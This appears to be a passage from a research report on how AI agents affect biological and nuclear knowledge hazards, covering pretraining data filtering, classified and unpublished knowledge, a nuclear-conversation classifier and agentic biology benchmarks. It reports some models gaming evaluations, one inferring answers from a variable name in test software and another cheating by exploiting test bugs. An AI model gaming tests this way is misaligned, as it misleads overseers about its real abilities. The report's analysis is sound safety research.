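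The trial also didn't test an agent that searches by itself, which is the ability in dispute here. For security reasons, the participants used GPT-4 without web browsing or other tools. OpenAI therefore compared people searching alone with people who searched and also used a model that had only its stored knowledge. A small difference between those groups in 2024 can't settle whether an agent that does its own searching adds much to a search engine.

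Models have improved a great deal since then, and later trials, such as Active Site's, have tested practical work rather than written plans, with mixed results. A direct test of the footnote's claim would still need a different design. Researchers would give one group a search engine and another an agent with the same search engine, assign both groups the same harmless research tasks, and vary how widely the necessary facts were scattered. If the footnote is right, the agent's advantage should stay small even on the tasks with the most scattered facts.

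### Filtering in protein models

Language models can read an abstract because they have learned to read in general. Biological AI models work on different material, so the open-book result may not carry over to them. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) examined ESM-2, a family of models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. They trained versions at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and withheld different sets of viral proteins from the training data. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

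The researchers then tested how well the models filled in hidden parts of a sequence, predicted the effects of mutations and identified which distant parts of a protein touch each other. Filtering lowered performance on viral proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Filtering also had a larger effect in larger models. From the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196. When viral proteins were withheld, it rose by only 0.071, or 36% as much. For non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost the same, at 0.232 and 0.231.

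This bears directly on the claim that danger comes to depend on general ability. The larger filtered models were better in general, but most of that improvement did not extend to the subject missing from their training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar pattern in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, where filtering also reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. So in both kinds of model, at modest sizes, greater scale did not make up for missing data, though access to the text did in *Deep Ignorance*.

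The results differed greatly between virus families. In the largest model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the loss in filling in hidden parts of sequences. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions of mutation effects had become worse. Some other families showed almost no change. Someone who wanted to protect a particular family would need results for that family, because the average across families could be very misleading.

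A narrow filter achieved much of the effect of a broad one. In the 650-million-parameter models, the filter for human-infecting viruses removed 0.11% of the entries and the broadest filter removed 4.8%. The broadest filter withheld about 42 times as much data but increased the models' error on viral sequences by only 1.6 times as much. Neither filter gave durable protection, because further training on withheld sequences restored the lost performance with modest resources, though larger models needed more.

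Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design that is relatively weak on viral proteins. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, and no one yet has a way to convert such scores into a level of danger. They also did not test existing protein models that consult related sequences while making a prediction, the nearest equivalent to retrieval. They suspect that filtering would be less effective against these models, as it was for language models. So far, the study supports filtering only for protein models that rely solely on what they learned in training.

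### What filtering can still do

Filtering can still be worthwhile when a user can't easily supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one after further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards added after training failed much sooner. They argue that an attacker may find good data harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and the accompanying collection of papers cost more than $200,000 to build, and truly dangerous material could be much harder to assemble. They add that nobody yet understands how the effort of building such a collection relates to how well a model learns from it.

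Developers may also be able to strengthen the effect of filtering by actively suppressing the unwanted subject during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested this combination in *DETER*, using medical knowledge as a stand-in. A model with 1 billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as much additional medical text to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. This makes it harder to put knowledge back into the parameters, but it would matter much less if the model could look the answer up, unless suppression also damaged its ability to understand what it read.

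For this reason, a post on O'Brien's page at LessWrong, an online forum, calls filtering alone insufficient for open-weight models. The post expresses concern that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and predicts that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models improve. This is plausible for published information, but the protein results give reason to doubt it when the missing data can't be looked up, because in that case filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

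### Databases for vetted users

O'Brien and colleagues also see a possible use for the open-book result. Since a filtered model can work with knowledge it has never stored, a company could keep dual-use knowledge out of the model and put it in a separate database. Everyone would get the same model, but it would search the database only for users the company had vetted, such as a biologist at a known institution.

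Other proposals also separate trusted users from the public, but do so by changing the model. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users a fully capable one. A developer could make the second model at reasonable cost by teaching the missing content to the filtered one, rather than training from scratch. *Mark, Don't Erase* keeps the knowledge in a single model and trains it to refuse unless the company's own software inserts a special marker. Using one model is convenient, but the dangerous knowledge remains in its parameters and is protected only if no one else can trigger the marker. The database is safer in this respect because someone who stole the model would not get the knowledge.

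The database proposal can work only if the company runs the model on its own servers, since it can't control what people connect to a downloaded model, and if the information is hard to get elsewhere. The papers behind WMDP came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so anyone with a web browser could still find them if the company locked copies in a database. A model with ordinary web search could often find them too. The company would also have to restrict the model's general search, which would make the model less useful for harmless biology.

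Vetted access makes more sense for data that no one has published yet. Maiwald and colleagues see their results as encouraging for data controls, because their models needed sequences from a viral family to predict it well and did not generalise readily from other families. But they note that most of the relevant protein data is already public. A control introduced now could cover newly collected sequences and unpublished measurements, but the existing archives would stay open to any person or agent able to search them.

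## Finding what cannot be retrieved: classified, redacted and unpublished knowledge

For some hazards, no search tool can reach the decisive information, because a government has classified it, an editor has cut it or a laboratory never wrote it up. How an AI agent can respond depends on why the information is missing and who holds it.

| Class of missing information | Who holds it | How it leaks, or how others rediscover it | What a capable agent changes |
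|---|---|---|---|
| Public but scattered | No one in particular: it sits in papers, appendices and databases | Someone collects the pieces and sees how they fit | Collecting becomes cheap, and seeing the fit becomes easier |
| Written but unpublished | Laboratories, companies and individual scientists | Staff change jobs, firms sell records, other laboratories repeat the work | The agent can infer some expertise, but can't look up a private measurement |
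| Removed from publication | Authors, editors, reviewers and anyone who saw a draft | Drafts circulate, and the printed remainder guides other researchers | The agent can fill gaps that follow from the remainder or from similar papers |
| Classified by law | Governments, their contractors and cleared staff | Spies, mistaken declassification, independent discovery | The agent can repeat reasoning from open science, but can't replace test data |

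Most hazards draw on more than one class of knowledge. Someone judging a hazard could list the facts it requires and ask whether people first learned each one by reasoning or by experiment. An agent can repeat the reasoning but needs a laboratory to repeat an experiment, though it may be able to predict the result if enough similar results are public.

### Scattered facts and the compilation problem

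Harmless public facts can become sensitive when combined, which is known as the compilation problem. A 2009 US executive order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals a sensitive connection that no single item reveals. EBRC (2026), a US research consortium for engineering biology, describes the same problem in federal biological data. Combining records that each carry little risk can identify people in a study, or let someone reconstruct characteristics of a pathogen that no single database reveals.

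Reviewers who check documents one at a time will miss such combinations, and there are too many combinations to check them all. If 200 public documents contain ten relevant facts each, the 2,000 facts form 1,999,000 pairs. At one minute per pair, a reviewer would need more than 16 years of full-time work. Some sensitive compilations also involve more than two facts.

The large number of possible pairs of facts used to protect the secret, because an attacker had to sort through them too. Most pairs reveal nothing, and picking out the few that matter takes an understanding of the subject. An agent may have some of that understanding, so this is the class in which a knowledge hazard most easily becomes a general-capability hazard. Righetti and colleagues expect that agents could create new datasets from results now spread across the appendices of separate articles. In their case study, an agent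 used public records to assemble a substitute for a dataset that earlier researchers had deliberately withheld.

EBRC proposes a shared federal system with tiers of access, because combining the data without such controls would give bad actors a single target. That can work for records the government still controls. When the facts are already public, the government can restrict only their compilation, as the United States has tried to do with information about nuclear weapons.

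### Nuclear secrets that outsiders worked out

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data. It covers information about designing, making and using nuclear weapons, producing the plutonium and enriched uranium they need, and using those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because the law restricts it from the moment it exists, whoever created it. A private citizen who works out a weapon principle from library books can therefore hold restricted data without having seen a government file.

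Officials understood early on that secrecy depends on how well other people can reason. When General Leslie Groves and his advisers decided what to publish about the wartime bomb project, they considered it a reason to release a fact if outsiders already knew it or could deduce it.

In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, tested how much outsiders could deduce from unclassified information. It paid young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive. Three took part, two at a time, with basic computing and technical support. By April 1967 they had spent three person-years on the task, and the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged their design credible.

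The experiment is good evidence that classification had not kept basic weapon design away from a small, trained team. But the physicists produced no nuclear material and built nothing, and the public account is a heavily redacted summary. Obtaining the material is usually harder than designing the weapon, so an agent that did three person-years of design in a week might add little to the overall danger. The participants also had doctorates, so the result supports the premise that general skill can replace secret knowledge only for people who are already highly skilled. An agent that also supplied the physics would let more people repeat the exercise.

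The Progressive case of 1979 involved a less specialised investigator, the freelance journalist Howard Morland. The American monthly *The Progressive* had commissioned him to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production, and he gathered material from public sources and interviews. When a member of Congress sent some of Morland's questions about plutonium production to the Department of Energy, the department classified them. In his article, Morland claimed to explain the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The department sued, arguing that the article contained restricted data even though Morland had compiled it from public sources, and in March 1979 Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. During the appeal, a newspaper printed another writer's account of the same subject. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article later that year. No higher court ruled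 on whether the government may suppress a secret that a citizen has worked out independently.

A secret that consists of one idea is hard to keep, since several outsiders may reach it independently. Trying to suppress it can also draw attention to it. When the government sued to suppress Morland's article, it signalled to readers that the article was worth suppressing, which is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard. AI developers face a similar problem, because a model that refused to answer only when a user's guess was correct would confirm the guess. Refusing to answer any questions on the topic would reveal less.

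Understanding the idea behind a weapon is also far from enough to build one. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, and nobody can derive the measurements from those tests by reasoning from the principle. Such data can still leak, and CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that joint work between AI companies and the weapons laboratories moves sensitive data through more organisations, some with weaker security than others. Classified weapons systems remain on isolated networks, but much of the research around them does not. For such data, an agent's access is a bigger concern than its ability to reason.

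### Testing models for nuclear secrets

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, leads the government's tests of advanced AI models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the department's *AI: Strengthening National Security at DOE*. It can check a model's answers against the classified facts, which a company can't. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that an October 2024 presidential memorandum called on the department and other agencies to test AI systems in classified settings.

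The most detailed public account of this work is Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. NNSA staff spent a year probing the company's Claude models in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that company staff could read. Anthropic used it to build a classifier that monitors conversations, and announced the result in August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

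On several hundred artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations rare in real traffic, so the overall accuracy won't carry over. The test also doesn't rule out false alarms. If it had included 100 harmless prompts, flagging none of them would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3%, or 30,000 in every million harmless conversations. Anthropic did find false alarms after it deployed the classifier on a share of its traffic, when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. The classifier also caught test queries from company staff who didn't know it was running.

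Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the exercise is largely beside the point. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon* reports her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is unnecessary if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She is probably right about test data and other results that exist only in classified files. For everything else, the obvious counterexample is the Nth Country Experiment, whose physicists had no access to nuclear secrets either. The NNSA's tests might show whether today's models could do what those physicists did.

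Anthropic's account gives no results from the year of probing and does not discuss compilation. Compilation is hard to monitor because each question may be harmless on its own. A defender would need to review many conversations together, including those no classifier had flagged. Anthropic has a tool that reviews groups of conversations, but describes using it only to clear false alarms among conversations the classifier had already flagged.

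An agency could test compilation directly by giving a model only public documents and having cleared experts score how close it came to a classified fact. The agency could publish the score and keep the transcripts secret. But the score could also be sensitive, because other countries would learn from a high one that public sources are enough to get close to the fact. Outsiders may therefore never see the best evidence on compilation, and they could not infer the result from the agency's silence.

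### The dispute over two influenza papers

US law has no equivalent of restricted data for biology. When openly funded research produces a dangerous result, officials usually have to ask scientists and editors to hold something back. The best-known request concerned two papers written in 2011, one submitted to *Science* by Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other to *Nature* by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each team had produced a laboratory virus, derived from H5N1 bird flu, that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people.

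In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding. The editors took it seriously but wanted the government to find a way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, such as those monitoring wild viruses for similar changes.

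No one set up such a system in time. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the advisory board considered revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It no longer thought the papers would immediately enable misuse. It had also heard new evidence that knowing the specific mutations could help with surveillance, and it worried that withholding results would discourage countries from sharing information about influenza. The Dutch government also required Fouchier to obtain an export licence for his paper, and granted the licence in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both papers included the methods and the mutations.

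The dispute shows that redaction is hard to sustain when many legitimate users need the missing part and no one has arranged to supply it. It doesn't show that redaction fails to protect information, because the journals never printed a redacted version. The request also came after Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September 2011 and after reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts.

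Readers of a redacted paper still learn that a result is possible and what sort of work produced it. If an editor has removed a standard method, an agent could probably supply it from other papers. An experimental outcome is harder to replace, because the agent must predict it or find a similar result elsewhere.

Careless labelling can also reveal withheld information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, describes a test in which the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The evaluators did not tell the model that only one would, but some trial versions worked this out from a variable name in the testing software. Similarly, an editor who removes a sentence can leave the same fact in a file name or a figure, and an agent can persist until it has checked them all.

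### Know-how that no one has written up

Much laboratory knowledge is missing from the literature because nobody had a reason to publish it. A scientist may keep a protocol full of small corrections that no journal would print. This know-how differs from skills that people can't put into words, because its owner could write it down if asked.

For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write out laboratory protocols they had used themselves. If they had adapted a protocol from a publication, they had to change at least several steps substantially. They then wrote three questions per protocol, each describing a realistic mistake and the failed result, and the model had to identify and fix the problem. The final test has 156 questions on 52 protocols, and OpenAI compared the model's results with those of 12 other scientists with doctorates. OpenAI also ran two related tests.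 One tests finding errors in published protocols, and 19 scientists provided the human baseline. The other is a multiple-choice test of insider knowledge, which includes questions that someone could normally answer only by contacting the researchers behind a paper or knowing people in the field.

| Test | Source of the questions | Expert standard | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
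| TroubleshootingBench | Scientists' own unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Published protocols with added errors | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Obscure insider knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

For the first two tests, the expert standard is the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile. For the third, it is the score of the experts' most common answers. The last column is an upper limit, because the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong. If refusals are excluded, the model scores about 57% on TroubleshootingBench.

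The model did better against experts on the unpublished protocols than on the published ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the lack of a published source were the main obstacle. The size of the difference means little, because different scientists set the two standards and the questions differ in style. But the result fits the view that a model can often diagnose problems in a procedure it has never seen by using what it knows about similar ones. The questions supplied the protocol and an accurate description of the failure, so they tested whether the model could use private know-how. A user without the protocol would still have to get it from somewhere.

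The answers to SecureBio's World Class Biology test often depend on insights that are unpublished or hard to find by searching. Experts score under 15%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 67.6%, excluding refused questions. The models must have inferred many of the answers or seen traces of them in obscure sources, but the scores don't distinguish between the two. Experts may score low partly because each specialist's knowledge is narrow.

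Drawing on his time running SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe reports in *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into a form others can read. He gives no figures, and the group is still studying the question. If he is right, much private expertise remains private only because no one has paid to have it written down, and AI companies now have reasons to pay for that.

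### Twenty decisions from private laboratory records

A less flattering result for AI comes from Gamow Labs, one of the businesses that sell such data, which builds test and training tasks from laboratory archives. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) used private records from drug discovery and genomics to make 20 tasks. Each task gave an agent the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, but withheld the laboratory's interpretation and its decision. The agent had to commit to a next step, and the researchers graded its answer against 20 to 22 pass-or-fail criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision.

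Five leading agents each attempted every task once. GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%, while the other three scored between 18.4% and 29.6%. With so few tasks, the uncertainty is wide, ranging from 34% to 48% for GPT-6 Astra. All five agents failed the same 182 of the 406 criteria, including all 13 about which experiment should come first. They passed 47% of the criteria that required identifying something but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking.

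Reilly and colleagues then took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task. The sentence directed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without stating the answer. With this hint, the model got all five decisions right, and its average score on those tasks rose from about 33% to 64%. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. The added sentence told GPT-6 Astra to prioritize the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, and its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20.

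The researchers conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but don't reliably use it. That is plausible, but the hints came from people who knew the answer. Much of an experienced scientist's contribution is knowing which evidence deserves attention, so a hint can supply expertise without adding any biological facts. The researchers also ran each hinted task only once and report no repeat runs without hints, so some of the improvement could be chance. The grading assumes the laboratory chose well, but another competent laboratory might have chosen differently. Gamow Labs also has a commercial interest in showing that models need more data of the kind it sells.

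LabBench provides little evidence on whether an agent can find private information, since every agent received the records. It suggests that having the records isn't enough when the user can't tell which part matters. An expert who can supply the one-sentence hint would get much more from the agent than a novice would. But this protection may be temporary, because the company offers to produce such tasks at scale. If developers train on them, the models will learn the judgement that the laboratories never published.

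### Measurements that no one has released

Expertise is easier to reconstruct than experimental results. OpenAI has three new tests based on unpublished measurements from outside scientists, meant as harmless proxies for the ability to design dangerous biology. In one, GPT-6 Astra received about half of a company's measurements of how single changes affect a well-studied human protein and had to predict the rest. It scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. In another, it had to predict which mutations would appear over 30 days as viruses that infect bacteria evolved alongside small pieces of bacterial DNA. Even with analysis software and several biological AI models, its error was 13.13, well above the 9.40 or lower that would have concerned OpenAI. On the third, which covered interactions between viruses and animal cells, it scored 0.42, below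 OpenAI's level of concern of 0.75.

A better general model didn't consistently score higher. GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in the protein test, from 0.30 to 0.40, but not in the test of viruses and animal cells, where the earlier model scored 0.43. In a fourth test, on virus shells used in gene therapy, the two models scored 0.528 and 0.529. These results support the view that secrecy still works for facts that come from costly experiments. A model can't infer a measurement if the biology is too complicated and too few similar measurements are public. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

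OpenAI calls its levels of concern preliminary, and they rest partly on a survey of 14 experts, so a model that falls short of them isn't necessarily useless. A rough prediction can still help someone with a laboratory by reducing the number of experiments they need to run. Withholding measurements therefore gives the most protection against people who can't make their own.

### Tiered access to new pathogen data

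If measurements are the hardest information for agents to replace, there is a stronger case for controlling them than for controlling explanations or methods. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which sort new data by how much the data would help an AI model learn something dangerous.

| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Main condition of access |
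|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | None, though a provider may monitor use |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
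| 4 | Changes that strengthen such traits beyond known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, sending their code to a secure computer that holds the data. Only checked results could leave. Health researchers already use these environments for patient records, though not for training large AI models. The secure computer would accept no incoming internet connections, and a model trained on the most hazardous data could not leave in raw form. An outside agent could therefore retrieve neither the data nor the raw model, however well it searched.

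The proposal tries to avoid what went wrong in 2012. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, so no one would be trying to recall a finished paper, and legitimate users would have a way to get the data from the start. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that these users should have access, but that no one should post the data where anyone can download them anonymously. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The rules would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants.

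The proposal has practical weaknesses, some of which it acknowledges. It criticises earlier research rules for relying on what scientists can "reasonably anticipate", then uses nearly the same phrase to define its own levels. Under the proposal, the board would replace that wording with objective lists of virus families, data types and quantities, but no one has written those lists. Secure computing on this scale would be expensive. Other countries would need similar rules, because a single open archive abroad could defeat the system.

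Delay could also lead to deaths. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the question of how the levels would have worked early in that pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But someone must first recognise the outbreak and decide to lift them, and in the first weeks of a new disease they may need the data to recognise it. A companion proposal in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), would keep almost all data open and have governments regularly reassess the exceptions.

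The largest uncertainty is whether a model needs measurements of what a virus does, or whether the genetic sequence alone can reveal traits such as transmissibility. The levels are based on the assumption that measurements are needed. Results from filtered protein models and OpenAI's tests give this some support. But Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viral variants survive and reproduce, and they say the levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequences. If the viral sequences that are already public are sufficient, controls on new measurements would slow legitimate researchers and provide much less protection than promised.

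## Measuring what agents can do with specialist tools

An agent that has the right data must still turn them into a prediction or a design, which in biology usually means running specialist software. A question set can't show whether an agent can do this, because the model only writes answers, which a grader compares with a key. In an agentic test, the model works inside an environment, usually an isolated computer with files, programs and sometimes web access. It takes a step, sees the result and decides what to do next, often dozens of times, and the evaluator scores the finished product. If the product is a program, the evaluator can run it to see whether it works.

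A model can describe a method correctly and still fail to carry it out, because it misreads a file or stops before checking its work. It can also succeed at something it couldn't have explained, by reading the manual, trying a command and correcting it from the error message. So a question set may overstate or understate what the model can do as an agent.

### Choices that change the score

The tools an agent receives can matter as much as the model. While Liu and colleagues were developing ABC-Bench, their agents kept looking online for a manual that the web tool couldn't fetch. The researchers put a copy in the working environment, since a low score would otherwise have reflected the web tool's limits rather than the agent's ability. But when evaluators supply a file, they no longer test whether the agent can find it. Lee and colleagues at RAND gave agents biological software that was already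 downloaded and prepared, so their results don't show whether an agent could have set it up.

Limits on time and tokens can hide an ability that a patient user would draw out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, checks whether each model had enough tokens, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Evaluators also work to deadlines. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

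The number of attempts matters too. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, but the higher figure is relevant only if the user can tell which attempt worked.

Safeguards can change which model ranks first on a test. On GDPx, a test of long workplace tasks in 11 fields by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, GPT-6 Astra comes first if the ranking excludes the three fields where safety filters intervened, including biology. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology, which SemiAnalysis attributed to the model's looser filters. Testing with safeguards on measures what an ordinary user gets by asking plainly, while testing with them off measures the ability that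 would remain if they failed. A ranking of models with different filters mixes these two measurements.

Automatic scores are misleading when a model gets the answer without solving the task. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts. Counting them as failures could understate its ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes would credit it with work it hadn't done.

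A comparison with experts depends just as much on the experts: who they are, which tools they may use and how long they have.

### Agents and experts on ABC-Bench

ABC-Bench, which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026, has three tasks. In one, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that would join into a given sequence. In another, it programs a laboratory robot to carry out a routine procedure. The third is a dual-use problem in sequence design for which no published method exists. A program checks each submission against several criteria and gives partial credit.

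Eight models attempted each task ten times. For comparison, the researchers hired biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and at least two years of programming experience. Between nine and 13 experts completed each task. They had up to five hours and could not use AI. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Experts' average | Range across models | Average of four models that almost never refused |
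|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.33 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.85 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 0.51–1.00 | 0.70 |
| Dual-use sequence design | 0.22 | 0.39–0.78 | 0.55 |

The headline finding is that every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. But on the dual-use task, three models refused every attempt and another refused about 90%, so that result depends on the remaining four. The scores exclude refusals, so Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect score for designing DNA fragments even though it refused 58% of that task. Nobody knows how it would have done on the part it refused.

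The median expert score was also easy to beat. On fragment design, the published average, standard error and percentiles are consistent with seven of the 12 experts scoring zero, four scoring about 0.75 and one getting full marks. In that case, any score above zero would beat the median. On the dual-use task, the percentiles imply that the seven lowest-scoring of the 13 experts averaged less than 0.05.

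These experts were probably better biologists than their scores suggest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they set each task as a coding problem, whereas an expert designing DNA fragments would normally use a dedicated design program or work by hand. Several experts made programming errors. They also spent an average of about five hours on each submission, so the time limit may have held some back. However, the experts had an advantage in that their instructions contained more biological hints than the agents' did. The comparison is good evidence that agents can outperform biologists who have to write code, but weaker evidence that they can outperform biologists working in their usual way.

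The researchers also conclude that agents are weaker where a task needs new reasoning. The average for the four models that almost never refused fell from 0.85 on fragment design to 0.55 on the dual-use task, but the experts' average also fell, from 0.33 to 0.22. Relative to the experts, two of the four models ranked higher on the dual-use task than on fragment design, one ranked the same and one ranked lower. The dual-use task may be harder for everyone, and with a single task we can't tell whether the models did worse because it was harder or because it needed new reasoning.

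The automatic score can also understate what a model can do. In three trials with a real robot, a person relayed error messages to the model until its program ran, and the DNA assembled correctly each time. The same model had done worse in simulation, and Liu and colleagues suspect this was because it didn't always test its own work.

### Choosing and operating biological tools

ABC-Bench mostly tests programming with general biological software. Lee and colleagues examined whether a language model can operate a biological AI model, which is closer to Sandbrink's concern. Their study, also from June 2026, tested seven leading agents, three of them built on open-weight models.

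The first part tested whether agents could choose the right tool. Agents with web access answered 61 questions, each in a multiple-choice version with 53 options and an open-ended version. In 32 of the questions, the agent had to name a program that performs a given function, such as designing a protein. Six of the seven agents scored above 80% on the multiple-choice version of these, and all did slightly worse on the open-ended version. The other 29 questions described a biological goal that carried some risk. Every agent scored lower on those, with many scores between about 30% and 70%.

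Refusals explain part of the drop, but agents that answered nearly everything also did worse. Agents may know what tools do but struggle to match them to a goal. Or the scenario questions may have been harder, since the researchers wrote them separately instead of adding a scenario to the same 32 questions.

For the second part, the researchers studied two tools closely. One predicts the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and agents had to reproduce calculations from the paper that introduced it. The other generates new protein sequences, and agents had to produce one that met some basic conditions. Each agent made ten attempts at every version of a task. Most agents that agreed to try could operate both tools, but not reliably. (Ten attempts give only a rough estimate: an agent that succeeds eight times could have a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%.)

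Agents often failed because of a single mistake in otherwise sensible work. Some agents submitted a protein of the wrong length. One model often abandoned the protein generator because it assumed the computer was too weak to run it, although it had been told the computer could. Agents also had trouble when the data they needed were in more than one place.

Small mistakes add up over a long task. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right with probability 0.95 completes all of them 36% of the time, or 60% if a user catches half of its mistakes. Lee and colleagues think their test probably understates the danger because each agent worked alone from a single prompt, so no user could catch its mistakes. They didn't test how much a user would help, however, and a novice might not notice that a protein had the wrong length.

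Giving the agents more biological information did not reliably help. On one viral protein, they did worse as the prompts became more detailed, perhaps because the detail drew them away from a source they needed. One added sentence had greatly improved the results in LabBench, but the people who wrote it already knew what the agent had got wrong. A user who knows biology may still be unable to predict where an agent will fail.

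Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused most of the work on viral proteins, or filters blocked it, so the study provides little evidence of what two of the strongest models could do there. Lee and colleagues consider such refusals a brittle defence.

The study had no human baseline and did not check whether any of the generated proteins would function. A real design project would produce many candidates, filter them and test the best in a laboratory. The results show that agents can make these tools easier to run, but not how much an agent would help a person who could read the documentation.

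### Why coding skill matters in biology

In both studies, much of the work was ordinary programming. Righetti and colleagues think this is why progress in coding now affects biological risk. Altering or building a biological model involves preparing data, adapting training code, running it and fixing errors. AI companies want their general models to do the same tasks in AI research. If the skills carry over, agents will get better at this part of biology even without training on biology.

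The argument is strongest for using existing tools, which already contain the biological knowledge, and the user mainly lacks the skill to run them. Altering or building a tool also requires data, and a lack of data may limit users more than a lack of skill.

The researchers' small case study of altering a model had no control group, and the improvement on new data was not statistically significant. The operator was an AI engineer with no background in biology, and the researchers acknowledge that someone with neither skill might not be able to do the same. They judge the real risk low because better public models already exist.

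Righetti and colleagues want AI companies to test whether agents can alter and build biological models, because most companies now test only whether their models give out dangerous information or operate existing tools. Developers of biological models test even less, and fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases come with safety tests, according to figures the researchers cite.

The Frontier Model Forum reached a similar view in its July 2026 brief, which calls for testing agents and biological tools together. A protein model can't plan a project, and a language model may be poor at predicting what a mutation does, so each could pass its own safety test even if the pair could do something neither can do alone. The brief also recommends testing whether agents can reproduce restricted tools from published papers. It reports no new measurements and relies on the RAND study and on Righetti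 and colleagues for what agents can do today, so it adds little independent evidence.

Testing every combination of agent and tool isn't practical. Seven agents and the 1,107 biological tools in the count cited earlier would make 7,749 pairs, not counting combinations of tools. Evaluators would save a lot of work if a general measure of agency could predict which agents will be good with specialist tools.

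### METR's time horizon

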